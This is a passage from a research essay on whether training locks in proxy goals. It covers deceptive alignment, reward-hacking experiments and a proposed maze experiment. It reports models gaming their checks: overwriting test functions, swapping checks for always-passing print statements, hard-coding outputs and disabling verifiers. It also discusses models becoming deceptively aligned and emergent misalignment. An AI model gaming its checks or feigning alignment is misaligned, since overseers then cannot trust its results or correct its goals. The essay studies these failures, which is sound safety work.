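An older argument, developed from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It starts with a model that already pursues a proxy and has some picture of the training objective. While the proxy is badly wrong, correcting it raises reward a lot. Once the proxy agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, a correction helps in only 1% of cases, so progress slows about a hundredfold. For example, a model trained to imitate what people would say might instead aim to say things people find reasonable. The two aims rarely lead to different outputs, so training corrects the difference slowly.

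Meanwhile, better general knowledge still raises reward, so the model's knowledge keeps growing while its goal hardly changes. As a result, the model may become deceptively aligned before its goal is correct, and from then on training no longer pushes the proxy towards the objective. In a toy calculation with invented growth rates, the model becomes deceptively aligned at step 125, long before its goal is correct.

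The two arguments differ mainly in whether the model starts with a proxy goal. The older one assumes that it does and concerns whether training can correct the proxy in time, while Wheaton denies that a pretrained model has to start with one. But the slowdown also affects a model that points to an almost correct concept of the training goal. Wheaton's argument therefore works only if the model understands the goal well from the beginning, or if its mistakes are common enough in training for updates to fix them.

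### How much understanding is enough?

One commenter on Wheaton's argument thought the disagreement came down to how well a model must understand the intended goal. If only a very good understanding is enough, a rough early one is just another proxy that resembles the goal. Call the rough concept X and the refined version X′. A model that pursues "X, whatever that turns out to mean" will move to X′ as it learns more. A model that pursues X as it currently understands it may use its later knowledge to keep pursuing X. The commenter didn't know which kind of goal is easier for a network to represent, but thought the answer would largely decide whether Wheaton is right.

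Wheaton replied that the network doesn't need to represent the open-ended phrase. He expects the later layers, which choose the output, to read the goal from concepts that the earlier layers compute, so when training improves a concept, the goal improves with it. A model that can't tell X from X′ can't hide the difference, and training on any case that reveals it moves the model's concept towards X′. Building a second, more accurate concept while leaving the goal attached to the old one would take many changes with no immediate benefit. A goal such as making paperclips lacks this protection, because the model represents it separately from the training goal.

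This answer works only while the model's goal and its understanding of the training goal share a concept. A network could learn X′ to answer questions about its training while its actions still depend on X. Another commenter objected that representing a goal perfectly in a model of the world is different from wanting it. The reply was that distinguishing cases would make the model want it. That would work only if the training data included such cases and the reward scored them correctly.

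Wheaton had suggested that fuzzy targets would make deceptive alignment less likely. The first commenter expected the opposite, because a complicated target makes simple proxies look better by comparison. Wheaton accepted the point and instead advised avoiding goals that call for maximising something. Pretraining reduces the problem if the model already represents the complicated target strongly enough to point to it.

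The same commenter doubted that the training goal would match the intended one. Raters have biases, and may reward a pleasing falsehood or mark down an unwelcome truth. If pretraining has given the model a concept of what raters like, that concept will predict reward better than "be honest" does in those cases. These distinguishing cases then push the model away from the intended goal, and its good understanding makes the change easier. Wheaton excludes models that pursue reward directly from his argument, but "get a high rating" is a proxy goal, so step 4 has to cover it.

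If a model does start with roughly the right goal, step 5 helps the designers. Another commenter argued that pursuing a reasonable goal keeps earning reward, so later updates mostly refine that goal. Experiments on reward hacking provide some evidence on whether good early behaviour lasts.

### Training curves with an available exploit

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, usually through a flaw in the scoring. Researchers can see whether honest solutions or exploits came first by counting both at every update. An exploit that appears after honest solutions counts against the order claim. However, unlike the proxy in the corner maze, an exploit can earn full reward on problems the model can't solve honestly. If exploits become more common than honest solutions, the reason may simply be that they earned more reward.

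Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small language models, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that also passed every test earned another 3. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Both went through the same sequence with each of five random seeds:

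1. From the first update to about the tenth, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass.
2. Until about update 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed.

By the end of training, Phi exploited the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, this Phi model solved 1.2% of new problems, while a copy trained without access to them solved 15.2%.

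The models began by attempting the exploit, but successful exploitation came last. They made these attempts from the first update, so the tendency must have come from earlier training. The early attempts therefore don't show that reward teaches simple strategies first.

The successful exploit seems to have depended on a shortage of reward from honest solutions. Phi kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never returned to the exploit, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited the number of correct solutions that could influence each update to between 50 and 10 out of 256 attempts. The successful exploit appeared earlier in both models when the limit was lower.

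The training method helps explain this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at one problem, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one attempt in 16 exploits the tests and the other 15 compile but fail, the exploit gets an update of strength 3.9. If seven of those 15 instead solve the problem honestly, the exploit gets an update of strength only 1, the same as each honest solution.

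This exposes a gap in Wheaton's argument. The prompts described each problem in ordinary language, so the models' main difficulty was solving the problems rather than understanding what their designers wanted. A model that understands a task gets no reward until it can also do it.

### When the honest solution comes first

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One held the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other checked the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the check passed. The training reward depended on whether the check passed, plus a small bonus for formatting. The researchers separately measured whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

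Only two of the eight models trained directly on this reward learned to exploit it, while the other six got better at the puzzle. So most of the models learned the intended solution first and kept it, even though the exploit would have earned the same reward.

A small change in earlier training reversed this for some models. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had all passed the check. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reward training, but several began to within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. In some runs, models switched from correct solutions to the exploit, so they learned the intended behaviour first but did not keep it.

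The fine-tuning examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on them, almost always disabled the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. As in the two-stage maze experiments, training in one stage affected what the model learned in the next.

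### What sets the timing

Researchers at Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, rewarded Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for following stated writing rules and, secretly, for using an unrelated word such as "silver" (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). They then varied the rules and measured how long the model took to use the word in half its responses.

| Scoring of the stated task | Reward for the stated task | Updates until half the responses contained the word |
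|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one rule | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word took over soonest when the model couldn't improve at the stated task, because the task was too hard or there was nothing left to gain. Prime Intellect reports a single figure for each version, so small differences may be due to chance.

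Words that the model used more often before training took over faster. In stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of responses before training and reached half of them after 18 updates. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 updates. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% by update 100. At 0.16%, a batch of 128 responses contains the word about once in five updates, so the policy gradient can rarely reinforce it. The starting rates for "Tuesday" and "copper" are rough, since they match one and two occurrences in 640 responses.

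How often a model exploits a flaw before training doesn't fully determine when reward hacking begins if other conditions vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3 model on programming problems with flawed scoring. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first update at which at least half the attempts exploited the flaw. A model that exploited the flaw more often before training could still reach onset later than one that exploited it less often.

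More attempts per problem could lead to an earlier onset. If a model tries an exploit 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one exploit, as will about 47% of groups of 64. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct solutions are rarer and compete less with exploits.

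They then built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four new problem orderings. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the new orderings than with four baseline orderings. The model, the reward and the set of problems were the same, so the ordering alone could determine whether the exploit took over before a developer stopped training.

In one of their environments, models could see a few example tests. Programs that were simply wrong but passed the examples were fairly common. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Their simulator estimates how much reinforcing an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others, and the problems with the strongest estimated effect had answers that used hard-coding or similar shortcuts. This may be why a rare exploit that works on many problems can overtake a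 common one.

### Exploits that are there from the start

Some models exploit a task before they have had any training on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models got high visible reward in simple test environments while doing badly on hidden safety objectives, and that reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

But a frontier model has usually had a lot of reward training before it starts a new task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning after pretraining is associated with substantially higher rates of exploitation on identical tasks, and cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero as strong evidence. An exploit that appears at the first update may therefore come from earlier reward training and not be the simplest strategy for the new task.

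Models also differ in how readily they learn to exploit. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended this behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or can't use an easier path. This is consistent with what Wu and Tang found when honest reward is scarce.

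### Long answers and reward models

For many tasks, developers can't write a program that scores answers, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that language models trained on human feedback can raise their scores by making their answers longer.

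The results on learning order apply more directly to reward models than to policies, because reward models learn from labelled comparisons and the argument for them doesn't need step 3. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time and the more accurate one 90% of the time, and the reward model represents length five times as strongly as accuracy. By the covariance formula from the linear case, length has a covariance of 1 with people's preferences and accuracy has 0.8. The reward model would at first learn more about length than accuracy, and could overrate long answers if training stopped early.

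A language model trained on those scores would write long answers because length earned reward. Length would then be a proxy for what people want, but the reward itself would favor it, so more training cases scored by the same reward model wouldn't correct the problem. The survey's observation doesn't show whether either network learned length before quality. Prime Intellect suggests a similar experiment that would reward some feature of the layout and test whether a model converges on bullet points, headings or numbers.

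### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in response to unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that later work found that training on low-stakes reward hacks can lead to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to cheat at the number puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming problems.

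One explanation, which fits the idea of goals as pointers, is that a pretrained model may already have a broad concept, such as acting in bad faith, that covers all the narrow examples. Strengthening that concept could be a smaller change than learning a rule that applies only to code. If so, the goal a pretrained model learns most easily depends on its existing concepts and may be much broader than the training task. The experiments show the broad change in behaviour, but they don't establish this mechanism.

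MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Wu and Tang cite for the finding that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, also provide evidence on timing. They taught models about exploits through synthetic documents, then trained them in coding environments with exploitable scoring. Scores on all six tests of misaligned behaviour rose at around the time successful exploits passed 2% of attempts. The scores didn't rise in a comparison run where a penalty discouraged exploits. Because broad misbehaviour appeared with the exploits rather than before them in these runs, it doesn't look like a simple early goal that later training failed to remove.

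### When the proxy is the easier goal

A proxy has no clear advantage when people often write about the intended goal, the prompt can state it, and the model can already achieve it some of the time. Most models in the number puzzle met these conditions, as did Phi on the easier programming problems. They kept improving at the intended task even though an exploit was available.

The proxy becomes the easier goal when honest attempts almost always fail, because only the proxy then earns much reward. It also has an advantage when the model has nothing left to learn about the intended task, or when the proxy appeared in earlier training, even in about 1% of examples. If raters or a reward model favour the proxy, a model that understands them well will adopt the proxy more easily.

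Simplicity explains little of this. Writing "silver" is about as simple as a strategy can be, but it took over late, and even later when the model could gain reward from the stated task. For pretrained models, step 4 would be more accurate if it claimed that the model already tries the proxy, and gets rewarded for it, more often than the intended behaviour. Whether that is true depends on the model's abilities, its earlier training and the scoring, so it can change during a single training run.

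## Experiments that would confirm or refute the argument

To test the order claim, researchers have to predict before reward training starts which goal an agent will learn first, and then test the agent repeatedly during training. No experiment described so far did both. Elliott and colleagues came closest, since their theory predicted that networks would learn simple policies before complex ones. But they estimated the complexity of each policy from networks that had already learned it, so they could not have predicted in advance which policy would come first.

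### What a confirming result has to contain

Researchers have to state the prediction before running the experiment, because "simple" has many definitions and one of them will usually fit whatever the agent learned first. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) argues that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely say beforehand what they expect a model to do. The main exception it names is a language model's pretraining loss, which developers can forecast fairly well from the model's size and computing budget.

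According to the argument, results from labelled data also apply to goals, so a forecast about goals should use a measurement on labelled data. The method of Marty and colleagues, which adds up a network's excess error on new examples as the training set grows, could provide that measurement.

For example, suppose the labels are yes or no and the feature is always right. Guessing takes 1 bit per example, so the first 100 examples take 100 bits. A network trained on those might then need 0.5 bits for each of the next 100 examples, one trained on 200 might need 0.2 bits for each of the next 200, and one trained on 400 might need 0.05 bits for each of the next 400. If later networks make no errors, the feature takes 100 + 50 + 40 + 20 = 210 bits. The prediction would be that an agent first learns the goal that takes fewer bits. Marty and colleagues did not follow single networks through training,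 so this would be a new test.

The agent must also face distinguishing levels throughout training, and researchers need a rule for deciding which goal it is pursuing at each point. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages automatically by comparing the mouse's move probabilities in all 14,520 possible states with those each candidate policy requires. They counted a policy as present when the distance between the two sets of probabilities was below 15% of its maximum.

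Finally, the prediction has to outperform the alternatives. Brown and Young compared their model with random guessing and with scores fitted directly to each finished agent, which show the best result a model of that type could achieve. A test of learning order needs similar lower and upper reference points, as well as alternative explanations of the order that don't appeal to simplicity.

### Frequency, chance rewards and mistaken beliefs

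Simple patterns are often also the most frequent. Language models first learn how common single words are, then pairs of words, then triples. A single word is a simpler pattern than a pair, but it also occurs at least as often as any pair that contains it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may actually favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns are common because of nature or the way people collect data.

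According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the time a network takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill occurs in training. The relation holds only for stochastic gradient descent, where the gradient signal is proportional to frequency. In the maze with the cheese in the corner 99% of the time, the corner is both the simpler destination and the more frequent one, so a network that learned it first could have done so because of either simplicity or frequency.

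*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other accounts of learning order. In some, a network learns tasks one after another because the tasks are imbalanced or build on each other. In another, broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrower skill. To test for missing prerequisites, an experimenter could teach the mouse to steer towards arbitrary spots before reward training. If the cheese goal then appeared much earlier, a missing skill, rather than the corner's simplicity, would explain the original delay.

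Chance rewards are a separate problem, because an untrained agent reaches some goals by accident more often than others. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a language model that could not solve the hardest version of a search puzzle before training, so it had no successes to learn from. When the researchers mixed in easier versions, it learned to solve every version. They believe the easy puzzles taught it skills it could reuse on the hard ones, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. Because the easy puzzles also gave the model its first rewards, the order of learning alone would not show whether their simplicity mattered in any other way.

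The remaining confound is that a mouse that runs to an empty corner might want the corner, or it might want cheese and wrongly represent the cheese as being there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents in grid worlds, which can fail to reach a goal while acting sensibly on an inaccurate picture of their surroundings. The paper decodes such a picture from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, and judges the model's moves against it. Applying this method to the mouse would show whether the network represents the cheese's location correctly while the mouse heads for the corner.

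Probes don't fully solve the problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural tests depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes depend on how researchers interpret internal states. It cites a study that treated sparse training signals as a sign of goal-directedness and trained classifiers to distinguish networks trained on sparse signals from those trained on dense ones. In an experiment that varies how often reward arrives, such a classifier could detect the reward schedule without revealing anything about the goal.

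Two checks would make a probe's result more convincing. Researchers could run the same probe on an untrained network, since Biderman and colleagues note that some interpretability methods give plausible results even for random weights. They could also alter the decoded position of the cheese inside the network and see whether the mouse changes direction.

### Thirty pairs of goals

The usual maze puts the cheese at the proxy's location in most levels, so an untrained mouse reaches both equally often. Varying the two goals' reward densities separately requires a separate object for each goal. Suppose each training room is an open 11×11 grid with a piece of cheese and a button. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. In most rooms, pressing the button delivers cheese and also earns 1. In the others, the distinguishing levels, the button looks the same but is empty, and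 pressing it ends the attempt with no reward. The intended goal is to get cheese, and the proxy goal is to press the button.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Availability | The button's picture has four times the contrast of the cheese's, or the reverse |
| How often the goals separate | The button is empty in 0%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% or 10% of rooms |
| Reward density | An untrained mouse earns reward from the button four times as often as from the cheese, equally often, or a quarter as often |

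These settings give 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 pairs of goals. Each pair gets newly drawn pictures, so a quirk of one picture can't determine the result for many pairs. The distance from the mouse's starting point controls reward density. Both objects appear in every training room and both goals require steering to an arbitrary spot, so neither goal has an advantage in frequency or prerequisites.

The experiment would have four steps:

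1. The researchers measure the cost in bits of each goal on labelled rooms, where the label is the correct first move towards one object and the other object's position carries no information. They use the same network and optimiser as in the reward training that follows.
2. They publish the 30 predictions and the scoring rule.
3. They train 11 agents on each pair with plain gradient descent, 11 with Adam and 11 with Muon. This makes 990 runs, about three times the number of agents Brown and Young trained. The agents in each group differ only in their random seed.
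4. Every 20 updates, they test a copy of each agent in rooms that contain only the cheese, only an empty button, or both at equal distances. An agent has acquired a goal when it goes fairly directly to the lone object in at least half of its attempts and continues to do so in the next five tests. The goal that comes first for most of the 11 agents counts as first for the pair.

If the measure had no predictive value, it would get 21 or more of the 30 pairs right about 2% of the time. This calculation counts pairs rather than agents because 11 agents trained on the same pair are not 11 independent tests of the theory. A measure that is right 80% of the time would reach 21 in about 94% of such experiments, and one that is right 70% of the time would reach it in about 59%. A score below 21 would therefore be stronger evidence against 80% accuracy than against 70%.

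With three optimisers, the chance of at least one scoring 21 or more by luck is about 6%, so the researchers should name one as the main test in advance. Plain gradient descent is the natural choice, because the theory of learning order is clearest there. Under Muon, strong and weak signals should grow together, and the goals' acquisition times should be closer. If the high-contrast goal had just as large a lead under Muon, the mechanism behind step 1 probably did not produce that lead.

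The measure also has to predict better than a rule that always picks the goal with the higher reward density. Availability and density favour different goals in 10 pairs and the same goal in another 10, and density favours neither goal in the rest. Only the 10 conflicting pairs compare the two rules directly. A measure no better than chance would be right in at least 9 of those 10 about 1% of the time, and in at least 8 about 5% of the time. If both rules scored 21 overall and each was right in 5 of the conflicting pairs, the experiment would not show that the learning-order results add anything to reward density.

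A mixed result is quite likely. A mouse that tries one behaviour four times as often gets about four times as many chances to be reinforced for it, which could roughly cancel the other behaviour's fourfold advantage in contrast. The researchers could then test a rule that combines frequency and contrast, but they would need new pairs because they would have chosen the rule after seeing these results.

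Each step so far tests only the order claim. To test the persistence claim, the researchers have to control which goal the agents learn first. They could hide the cheese from one group of agents during the first part of training and hide the button from another, then train both groups identically. If both groups end up with the same preferences, the early goal had no lasting effect. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar intervention in language models, in which researchers changed when a model developed its internal representation of syntax and confirmed that this led to a later jump in grammatical ability. Comparing results across the five shares of empty buttons would show how rare distinguishing levels have to be for the early goal to persist.

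This design uses the simplest account of a goal, which is whatever the mouse approaches. A mouse that presses an empty button may still want cheese and expect the button to supply it. The test rooms reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by placing the cheese and the button at equal distances, so that a mouse that wants cheese and can see some has no reason to prefer the button.

### Evidence for and against each step

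| Step | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training learns simple, available structure first | The labelled measure predicts the order when frequency is equal | Frequency predicts the order as well as the measure does | Dragutinović and colleagues, bright pixel |
| 2. Networks acquire goals as they acquire features | Agents begin to pursue goals in the order in which the network learns the matching features | The network represents one goal's object first but pursues the other goal first | Brown and Young, object scores |
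| 3. The order holds when the signal is reward | The measure wins when reward density points the other way | Reward density alone predicts the order as well | Elliott and colleagues, open room |
| 4. Proxy goals are usually simpler or more available | Most proxies that nobody planned cost fewer bits than the intended goals | Unplanned proxies cost as much or more | Marty and colleagues, colour and watermark |
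| 5. What a network acquires first stays | Agents taught different goals first keep different goals after identical training | They end with the same goal | Brown and Young, two-stage training |

The 30 pairs can't test step 4, which is a claim about proxies that arise unintentionally, because the researchers decide how available each proxy is. Testing it would require collecting real cases of goal misgeneralization, including ones where the intended goal was the easier of the two, and measuring both goals in each case. Collecting only the failures would bias the sample by leaving out cases where the agent properly learned an easy intended goal.

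### From a small room to a large model

Simon and colleagues describe a way to scale a network's settings with its width so that the best learning rate for a narrow transformer stays nearly the best for a wide one, which lets developers tune a small model and reuse the learning rate. Nobody has shown that the order in which networks acquire goals also carries over from small networks to large ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with networks of several widths and checking whether the predicted order and its accuracy stay the same.

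Biderman and colleagues report that checkpoints saved partway through a model's training are better predictors of what it will finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. If goals behave similarly, researchers would learn more about a large model's final goals from its early checkpoints than from a finished small model.

Pretraining complicates the comparison further. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already absorbed some of the structure in its data, so it needs fewer additional bits for complex features. The measurement therefore has to use the model as it was just before reward training, and the resulting predictions could be the opposite of those from a small agent trained from scratch.

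To test the order claim on a large model, outside researchers would need several things from its developers:

- The model just before reward training, and copies saved at nearly every update at first. In the experiments of Wu and Tang, the first phase of exploit attempts was over by about update 10.
- Records of how often the starting model already tried each candidate behaviour, and how often reward followed.
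- The optimiser, the mix of tasks and the scoring rule for each stage of training.
- Several rounds of reward training that start from the same saved copy with different random seeds. Repeating the whole of pretraining would cost far too much.
- Test cases, kept out of training, in which the candidate goals call for different behaviour.

The test cases are the hardest to supply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward favours the true goal on levels that distinguish it from the proxy. This is easy to arrange when the goal is a piece of cheese, but harder when the true goal is to answer truthfully and the proxy is to give the answer a human evaluator would accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even labels that are always correct do not determine which of these an agent learns, because both policies are optimal in training. Only questions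 that the evaluator would get wrong can distinguish them, so researchers need someone else who can establish the correct answers and score the test.

### Could a theory of averages name a goal?

Even a successful prediction of the order would not explain where the list of goals comes from. Simon and colleagues expect the emerging theory of deep learning to describe coarse, aggregate statistics of training, and they consider it too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare this theory to physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

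One influential hypothesis is that language models improve smoothly because they learn many small, discrete skills, called quanta, in the order that reduces their loss fastest. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), researchers have to find these skills after training and often can't interpret the ones they find. A theory like this could therefore accurately predict how fast the loss falls without showing that a model had begun to seek approval.

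Such a theory could still rank goals that people have already named, but their list may be incomplete. In the 30-pair experiment, the researchers supply "press the button" and "get cheese", and the measurement predicts which should come first. Researchers studying the corner maze might not have listed "move up or left whatever you see", and the agents that seemed to prefer colour were partly following the green part of the picture. If the real goal is missing, the measurement will still rank the other candidates, with no sign of a problem.

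Aggregate measurements could help researchers notice that a goal is missing from their list of candidates. In the maze, the local learning coefficient sometimes detected a change of policy that wasn't visible in behaviour. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating it for separate parts of a network, which might reveal new internal structure that doesn't yet affect the policy. If no listed goal explained a sudden change, researchers would have reason to look for another, and they would need behavioural tests or a study of the network's internals to identify it.
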